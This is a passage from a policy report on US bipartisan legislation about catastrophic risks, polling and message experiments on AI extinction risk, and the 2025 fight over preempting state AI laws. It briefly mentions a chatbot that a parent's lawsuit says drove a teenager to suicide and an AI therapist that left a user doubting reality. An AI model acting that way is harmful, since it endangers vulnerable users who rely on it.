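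The parties continued for a while to work together on preparing for the next pandemic. In 2022 Burr and Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, wrote a bill to fix weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed, and Congress put most of it into that December's spending law, including a new White House office for pandemic policy. Congress left out their proposal for an independent inquiry into the response to COVID-19, which was harder for the parties to agree on because it would have assigned blame.

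Burr retired in January 2023, and another set of authorities expired that September. The Senate's health committee had approved a renewal by 17 to 3. A House committee advanced its version on party lines because Democrats wanted it to address shortages of ordinary medicines. The lapse ended a program that gave companies a voucher for faster review of another product if they developed a drug against a listed threat. Companies had sold these vouchers for around $100 million each. BARDA and the national stockpile continued because Congress kept funding them, and short-term spending bills extended some other powers.

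Negotiators from both parties put a full renewal into a government funding bill in December 2024. Elon Musk, then an adviser to President-elect Trump, attacked the bill and wrongly said that it funded "bioweapon labs," when the passage concerned laboratories that study dangerous germs safely. Trump also opposed the bill, mostly for other reasons, and Congress passed a much shorter one without the renewal. The catastrophic risk act had passed as part of a larger bill, but the same approach failed for the renewal.

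Congress had still not passed a full renewal by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the parties had come to disagree about vaccines themselves. In August 2025 the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Trump's first administration had funded the rapid development of mRNA vaccines.

### Whether Congress cooperates best unobserved

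Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021 that Congress takes bipartisan action because the public is not watching. They called this the "Secret Congress." They reasoned that a popular bipartisan law improves the president's standing, so members of the other party have reason to oppose it, and their primary voters may punish them if they don't. Passing a bill that nobody has heard of gives the president no such benefit. Their examples include an overhaul of veterans' services, a ban on plastic microbeads and $35 billion for clean energy research, which passed without being called a climate bill.

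Bazelon and Yglesias therefore advised advocates without the votes to overpower the opposition to educate legislative staff, find sponsors in both parties, and avoid noisy campaigns. They suggested that many advocacy groups do the opposite because the groups need visible activity to show their funders.

Part of their support comes from *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee's study of about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Lee argued that because the president is the most visible leader of a party, members of both parties have a stake in whether the president's proposals succeed. Nearly half of the votes concerned matters that do not obviously divide left and right, such as space exploration. These votes split the parties about a third of the time when the president took no position, and more than half the time when the president took one. Presidents may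 tend to take positions on votes that are already contentious, which would explain some of the difference.

The 2022 act fits Lee's finding. Biden did not campaign for it, so Republicans could vote for it without giving him a victory. The preparedness acts also passed easily while no president treated them as a personal cause, but the 2024 renewal failed within days after the incoming president attacked the bill containing it. The catastrophic risk act put the phrase "existential risk" into federal law without a dispute. Senators evidently did not mind the phrase when using it blamed neither party and required nothing costly.

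But agreement may cause obscurity rather than result from it, because journalists pay less attention to bills that nobody disputes, as Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* points out. It also cites the infrastructure law of 2021, which received heavy coverage and still won votes from both parties in the Senate. The CARES Act is a stronger counterexample, since it passed the Senate unanimously under intense public attention and with a president eager for it. Frances Lee has since found, with James Curry, that more unified parties changed lawmaking less than the two had expected, as she explained in the Niskanen Center's *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters*. If laws still normally pass with votes from both parties, a list of little-noticed bipartisan laws doesn't show that the lack of attention produced the agreement.

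A fair test of how attention affects a bill would compare bills that were equally contentious at the start and then received different amounts of attention by accident. Nobody has that evidence for catastrophic risks. The preparedness act does not provide it, because its authorities lapsed both in 2018, when few people were watching, and in 2023, after the pandemic had made the subject contentious. Obscurity seems to reduce opposition to a bill, but it also means that legislators face no embarrassment when they miss a deadline. Sponsors of AI bills in the fall of 2026 could not keep their subject obscure, because researchers' warnings had already made it famous.

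### Money and enforcement

One reader of Slow Boring objected that Bazelon and Yglesias had confused authorizing money with appropriating it. Congress often passes laws that permit spending but never provides the funds. The essay cited a large water bill as proof that Congress still worked, and the reader replied that the bill got little coverage because it appropriated nothing.

The same objection applies with more force to the catastrophic risk act, whose duties depend on one another. FEMA must hold an exercise within a year of adding the response annex to federal plans, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. The act sets no deadline for the annex, so if the department never writes one, the later deadlines never take effect. As of 2026 there is no public sign that the annex exists, but outsiders cannot rule it out because Congress dropped the requirement to publish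 the strategy.

FEMA did begin a national exercise in April 2026 to test how well federal agencies, states and companies work together. Legis1 reports that the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such drills, though its account does not link the exercise to the 2022 act. FEMA is also short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk programs in February 2025. In August 2026 it warned that a hiring freeze and other steps had left FEMA at risk of "critically low staffing levels" for a major disaster, Frank (2026) reports in *GAO*. While FEMA struggles to staff its response to hurricanes, it is unlikely to assign many people to supervolcanoes.

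A House committee voted 57 to 3 to approve the FEMA Act of 2025, a bill to reform the agency, so members of both parties still value FEMA. The bill would use a formula to distribute some grants for reducing future disaster damage and add provisions on FEMA's oversight, according to Lee, Horn and Webster (2026) of the Congressional Research Service. The White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022 has had less protection. The Trump administration reportedly left it with almost no staff in 2025, although the law establishing it remained in force.

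A law can work without much public attention. Few voters followed the Nunn–Lugar program either, and it dismantled weapons for two decades. But it had up to $400 million from the start and produced results that people could count, and its two sponsors stayed in the Senate to defend it, Nunn for five more years and Lugar for twenty-one. Portman left the Senate eleven days after the catastrophic risk act became law. Peters did not run for reelection in 2026 and leaves in January.

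## Polls and experiments on how AI risk is described

Congress passed the catastrophic risk act with little public attention, but warnings that AI might end humanity were national news in September 2026. At least seven polling organizations published results on AI between September 16 and October 8. Most Americans thought AI was dangerous or moving too fast. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, and Trump's voters were especially reluctant to let other countries get ahead in AI.

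### How worried each party is

In a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The published tables cover 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). These percentages include only people who gave the strongest answer, so they leave out Republicans who thought the risks were real but less serious.

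On a milder question, majorities in both parties said that AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28 about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar results in both parties.

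Poll questions about extinction get very different results depending on the verb. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival," and found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The words "could" and "potentially" make it easy to agree. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents in a Politico poll the same month saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further than that finding, since a person can think something is possible without being terrified of it.

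Far fewer people think extinction is likely. The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 voters between May 29 and June 3, and about a quarter said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The poll came before the September warnings, so differences in wording may not fully explain the lower figure. Only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues, making it a low priority for voters, as nuclear war is.

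Most Americans also seem to be thinking of human misuse when they worry about AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. A politician who promises protection from dangerous AI could therefore win voters' approval with a law that targets criminals and hostile states but does nothing about loss of control.

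### Whether the gap is growing

When pollsters began asking about extinction from AI, Democrats and Republicans were similarly concerned. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth," and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute that year, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

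YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares poll results from 2023 and September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys from the same year, of about 1,300 adults each, that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The table lists these alongside the September polls.

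| Pollster | Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| | | Sept. 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Too little regulation | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| | | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| YouGov | Risks are very serious | Sept. 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
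| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | Sept. 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Worry about extinction has become more partisan since 2023 because liberals became more worried while conservatives' answers barely changed. The two Annenberg surveys show no measurable change in the partisan gap over regulation, given a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points for each party's figure. If anything, Republicans moved toward favoring more regulation.

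It is hard to say when the partisan gap on AI opened. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, asked Americans about 16 AI-related worries and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Conservatives were only slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Four months later, Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on regulation, but people can be equally worried about a technology and still disagree about whether the government should act.

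When opinion on climate change divided by party, Democrats' views also shifted first and Republicans' later. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, which gives Republicans a cue to worry less about AI and Democrats a cue to worry more, but so far only Democrats seem to have responded.

In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39 percent to 54 percent in about four months, while opposition among Democrats rose from 57 percent to 69 percent. A data center affects nearby residents of both parties, whatever they think about extinction. But someone who opposes one because of electricity bills may not care whether its computers are training a dangerous model.

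### Which party people trust

Polls appear to conflict over which party people trust on AI, mostly because they offer different answer choices. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. AP-NORC also let people say they trusted neither party or both equally. In that poll, 39 percent trusted neither, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally.

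Among people who picked a party, the two results are almost identical. Democrats got 53 percent in the Fox News poll (51 of 97 points) and 52 percent in the AP-NORC poll (23 of 44 points). The Fox News question did not show how many people had little faith in either side.

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI, based on interviews with 1,074 likely voters in mid-September. Likely voters differ from all adults, and those polled favored Democrats in general. Rasmussen's midterm forecast that month put Democrats 8 points ahead, and it even found them leading on national security, where Republicans have usually had the advantage. The Democrats' advantage on AI may therefore reflect the party's popularity more than anything it had said about AI.

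Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll summarized in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

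AI risk is not yet identified with either party, which makes a cross-partisan coalition easier to join. This also gives each party a reason to try to become identified with the issue before the next election.

### Safety and the race with China

Americans agree much less about slowing AI development when a pollster mentions what they might lose. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9 percent opposed it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

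Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down on AI and potentially fall behind other countries, and the public was split. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. AP-NORC found a similar division, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important. Slightly fewer than half of all adults called it highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control.

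A voter can take extinction seriously and still oppose a slowdown by one country without contradiction. Suppose, for illustration, that the voter thinks superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. If the United States slows down alone and China builds it a year later, the world gains a year but faces the same risk, now with China in the lead. If both countries slow down and use the time to halve the risk, the voter has a much better reason to support the slowdown.

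The nuclear freeze proposal answered this objection by calling for both sides to stop. A pollster could test whether the same approach works for AI by asking half of a sample about a slowdown by the United States alone and the other half about one that China had also accepted and that inspectors could verify. Comparing the existing polls can't show this because Quinnipiac and Politico surveyed different people and asked different questions, Quinnipiac about safety standards and Politico about falling behind.

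It is also unclear what people expect from the AI race with China. In the spring Annenberg survey, only 5 percent of adults thought AI would have a positive effect on American competition with China over the next decade, and 43 percent expected a negative one. Republicans were about as pessimistic as everyone else. Some respondents may have meant that the United States would lose, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous. These two concerns would call for opposite policies.

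### The distraction argument

Some researchers think warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing to people. When prominent figures signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored present ones, such as exploited workers and biased systems. A 2025 Brookings commentary made a milder argument, advising policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms.

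In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the argument that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans beforehand. Some participants read news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about each kind of risk.

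Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts.

Legislators have limited time, and a committee that spends three days on superintelligence cannot spend those days on biased hiring software, however concerned its members are about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study committees, newspapers or research funders, so the distraction argument could still hold for institutions. Testing that would require tracking hearings, bills and grants before and after prominent extinction warnings, and accounting for other changes over the same period.

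The experiments also measured only concern about AI, so they do not show whether warning people that AI could cause extinction makes them care less about pandemics, or whether warnings about other dangers make them care less about AI.

### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Campaigners want to know which message makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public interest in AI risk.

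The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random from a set of 18, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message gets a high score if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also performed most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

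The ranking of these particular messages is precise because each was shown roughly 3,500 times, for a total of about 64,000 showings. The ranking of themes is less certain because each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One message, about an AI therapist that left a user doubting reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

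A forced choice also exaggerates rivalry between themes. One of the 18 messages has to finish last even if all of them would persuade people, and the study had no control group that read no message. People who picked a jobs message over an extinction message did not necessarily reject the extinction message. Hoes and Gilardi let participants express concern about every risk and found no trade-off, so the two studies' results are compatible. Extinction is a less popular way to introduce the subject, but mentioning it doesn't appear to weaken concern about other risks.

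A bigger problem is that people may not act on the message they choose. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not count petitions or calls. Their focus groups also give reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

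Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. The first reason has weaker support than it sounds, because it draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. A large replication project, *Many Labs 4* (2022), failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic effects.

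The third reason is more persuasive, though nuclear war is an awkward exception. The 1983 television film *The Day After* frightened millions of Americans with an event that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The freeze campaign's doctors got around the problem by describing an attack on the audience's own town. A campaigner on AI could try something similar, but there is less agreement about what an AI catastrophe would look like in a particular town.

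### An evening at Harvard

The most direct test of an argument that AI could cause human extinction comes from a very small and unusual audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments as well as drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

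In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent.

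The median answer rose from the range centered on 50 percent to the one centered on 70 percent. This exaggerates the change, because the median can only move from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The experts may have been better able to judge the counterarguments, or they may have had firmer opinions, but ten people are too few to tell.

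The attendees were not typical citizens. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no comparison group, its second survey came straight after the event, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

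The result does show that an hour of blunt argument about extinction will not always drive away an interested audience. The survey had no question about party, so it cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats would have reacted alike.

### What the experts disagree about

A warning can also fail because listeners hear equally qualified people deny it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied this conflict in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which covers science and technology. They used several language models together to break each speaker's reasoning into premises and classify each premise as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

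The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of them. The figure was only 37 percent for conclusions about jobs, where two people can expect different things and both be right because they are describing different industries, whereas conclusions about existential risk all concern whether humanity survives.

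The speakers rarely disagreed about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both considered extinction unacceptable. LeCun expected countermeasures to keep pace with threats, for example through personal AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that a self-improving system would have to avoid serious errors forever, and that people would get no second chance if it failed. Their dispute was about how quickly AI would gain new abilities and whether people could recover from mistakes.

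This is encouraging for cross-party work, since evidence can in principle settle a forecast more easily than a moral conflict. It also differs from the climate debate, in which many Republicans disliked the remedy before they considered the evidence. But Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, not voters or senators, and analyzed their public arguments, which may differ from their private reasons. A politician whose donors own AI companies could state a forecast for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

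### Whether to name extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships. They reason that worry about everyday harms will make AI a more important issue for voters, that politicians will respond with new rules, and that these rules will also reduce the larger risks. Their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on employment and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Respondents ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment.

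Others would stress security. Messages about weapons did better with Trump voters than with most other groups, and a conservative can support controls on weapons without sounding like a Democrat. But talk of national security invites the reply that the United States must build the most powerful systems first.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for explicitly describing the risk as extinction. In their book, they contend that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so people who mention the danger as though they were ashamed of it teach others to find it shameful.

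Much of this dispute depends on which law the campaigner wants. Parents' anger at chatbots could help pass a bill on age checks or protections for suicidal users, but it would do almost nothing to stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. A worldwide halt would cost companies and governments an enormous amount, and it is hard to see how worries about homework and companionship could justify that cost. So far it is only a hope that everyday concerns could help indirectly, by creating agencies and regular inspections that later deal with larger dangers.

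In autumn 2026, after months in which researchers had openly warned that AI could cause human extinction, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. This weakens the strongest claim against mentioning extinction, the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. There is better support for the milder claim that worry about extinction does not turn into political action. In June, a quarter of voters expected extinction, but very few treated AI as a top issue.

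Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, discussed that poll with two colleagues, including Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who worried that only a crisis would make voters give AI more weight. The magazine's director of political data compared AI with abortion, on which polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. If AI follows that pattern, message tests taken in quiet periods may be a poor guide to what people will respond to after a disaster.

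A coalition may do better to let different speakers give different reasons. A trade unionist can talk about jobs, a retired general about weapons and a scientist about extinction, provided that each believes what they say and all want the same bill. The Harvard audience and the Seismic Foundation's respondents heard each argument on its own, so neither study shows how well the arguments work together.

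### What remains untested

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling other issues existential lowers concern about AI, which is the central claim of people who think political exaggeration has weakened the word. The polls can't test it either. Threat language and concern about AI have both risen in recent years, contrary to what the claim predicts, but concern might have risen further if politicians had exaggerated less.

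In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons, world war, an act of God and AI. Ten percent were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, while 17 percent were concerned about none. If two-thirds of people had worried about each cause and these worries were unrelated, only about 3 percent would have worried about all nine. This suggests that people who fear one catastrophe tend to fear others too, rather than worry about one danger simply displacing worry about another. However, some people may just give the same answer to every question in a list.

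In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three of the most likely causes of extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The most common choices were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent).

The experiment suggested earlier, in which only one of two groups hears campaign alarms before both get the same real warning, would also work for AI, but it would have to be large. If 60 percent of people would normally be concerned by the AI warning, researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point drop. Detecting a drop that was 3 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats would take roughly four times as many people. Such a study would be expensive but feasible, since the largest climate experiment had more than 59,000 participants.

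The AI message experiments described here also did not present their headlines and slogans as coming from a Republican or Democratic leader, although climate research suggests that the speaker's party can matter more than the words. The researchers did not check months later whether the effects had lasted, or test the messages on legislators. A message that does well with an anonymous sample could still fail if a president attacks the person delivering it.

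## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Whether AI divides the parties depends on legislators as well as voters. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of state legislators and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado to examine why some AI bills win votes from both parties and others divide them. Its account helps explain why the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a provision that would have penalized states for regulating AI. The provision was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

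### What state legislators thought in 2021

The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. No one from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators, and people already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

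Of those who answered, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, were highly concerned about AI's social and ethical risks. They disagreed more about methods. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The parties also split where AI touched an older dispute, such as policing, where 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police using AI to predict crime outweighed the benefits. They differed little on self-driving cars, at 28 and 31 percent.

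The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the six-point difference over social and ethical risks has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the parties disagreed about policing, but weak evidence that they agreed about the risks. It predates ChatGPT by a year, and none of its questions concerned extinction or loss of control.

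### Four partisan triggers

For the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues read the votes, testimony and speeches on five state laws.

| Law | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to how pretrial risk software works | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews job interview videos | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from some employers using AI | Both parties, with a small group of Republicans opposed |
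| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their own systems for discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition for police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans |

They identified four "partisan triggers", features of a bill that can set the parties against each other. One is how people define the problem. Idaho's bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and at first it required proof that the software was free of bias. One opponent denied that the racial bias existed, and a defense lawyers' representative said the existing bail system was the real injustice. The Republican sponsor, Chaney, then argued instead that the public should at least be able to "see inside the black box." He dropped the bias test, and the bill, which had only narrowly left its committee, passed without opposition.

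What a law requires can also divide Republicans. In Illinois, they readily accepted a duty to tell job applicants about AI. Two years later, some of them balked at an amendment that required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied only on AI to choose interviewees. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water."

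The people and groups who take part in the debate also send signals through the positions they take. On Colorado's insurance bill, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for sweeping changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. On the facial recognition bill the next year, six academics all favored restrictions, and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a trade association and one from the software company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

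The last trigger is the policy area, or "subsystem," to which a bill is assigned. Each area has its own committees, lobbyists and long-running disputes. A bill about police technology alone would have become part of the long argument over crime, but the Colorado bill also covered schools, which made it harder to treat as a vote for or against the police. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of move subsystem shopping, in which a sponsor who needs votes from both parties places a new issue in whichever policy area divides them least. AI suits the tactic because it can plausibly belong to education, labor, defense or consumer protection.

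Industry sometimes pushes Republicans toward regulation. The American Bail Coalition, whose members lose business when courts rely on risk software instead of bail, helped draft the Idaho bill. An established industry that AI threatens may want rules, and it usually has better connections in a state capitol than a young software company.

Colorado's two bills differed in their witnesses, policy area, tools and definition of the problem, so nobody can tell which difference won over the Republicans. The researchers only partly acknowledge this weakness. The study also covers only bills that passed and infers strategy mostly from the public record. Its warning about "pseudo-consensus" is more convincing. Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step while Republicans accept it to head off a stronger one, so their agreement ends when someone proposes the next step.

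### How the moratorium collapsed

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, promoted a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation." Republicans put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The first version would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but Republicans later made it a condition of federal broadband funding. The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's technology advisers supported it.

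Republicans who objected had several reasons. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter defending states' right to make their own rules. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws or feared losing popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect the Elvis Act, her state's law against using AI to copy musicians' voices without consent. She also warned that technology companies would keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

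Democrats mostly talked about consumers. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said states needed to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes and make self-driving cars safe. Her committee statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists opponents "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress," a leading conservative and a leading liberal think tank, along with 40 state attorneys general. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. One parent, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says drove her 14-year-old son to suicide.

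Cruz tried to save the measure by negotiating with Blackburn over the last weekend in June. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice. But the exemption excluded any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and almost any company subject to one of these laws could claim that it did. The Institute for Law and AI warned that this wording would lead to more litigation, according to the magazine Reason. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing problems with the language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Inside Privacy lists Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey as the other sponsors.

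The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted to remove his own measure, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote Cruz's view that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. An opponent of the moratorium also thought it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. The 99 votes for removal therefore exaggerate the opposition, because senators who would have accepted the compromise had no reason to defend a measure that had already lost. The governors' letter is better evidence of a real split among Republicans, because the governors signed it while the outcome was still open.

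### Why preemption did not divide the parties

The four triggers fit this episode well. Opponents defined the problem as children's safety, artists' livelihoods and the authority of the states, none of which is a distinctly Democratic concern. After the deal failed, Cruz defined it in more partisan terms, blaming China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he said wanted to "mandate woke AI." He did not mention the Republican governors.

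Striking the moratorium was unusually easy to support because it created no regulation, agency or cost. A Republican who disliked binding rules on companies could vote for it as comfortably as a Democrat who wanted more of them.

Industry support counted for less than might have been expected, given that Republicans in the 2021 survey put private companies much higher than Democrats did on the list of people to consult about AI. Nashville's music business played much the same part as Idaho's bail companies, giving a conservative senator a business reason to favor regulation. The debate was also largely about child protection and states' rights, which Republicans could take up without sounding like Democrats. Putting the measure in a broadband program gave rural senators another reason to worry.

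Extinction hardly came up in these arguments, although AI safety advocates were among the moratorium's opponents. But opponents who wanted to protect singers and teenagers also preserved the states' power to act on catastrophic risks, whether or not they believed in them. Later in 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to plan against disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The moratorium would have pressured both states not to enforce such laws.

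### From an executive order to a federal floor

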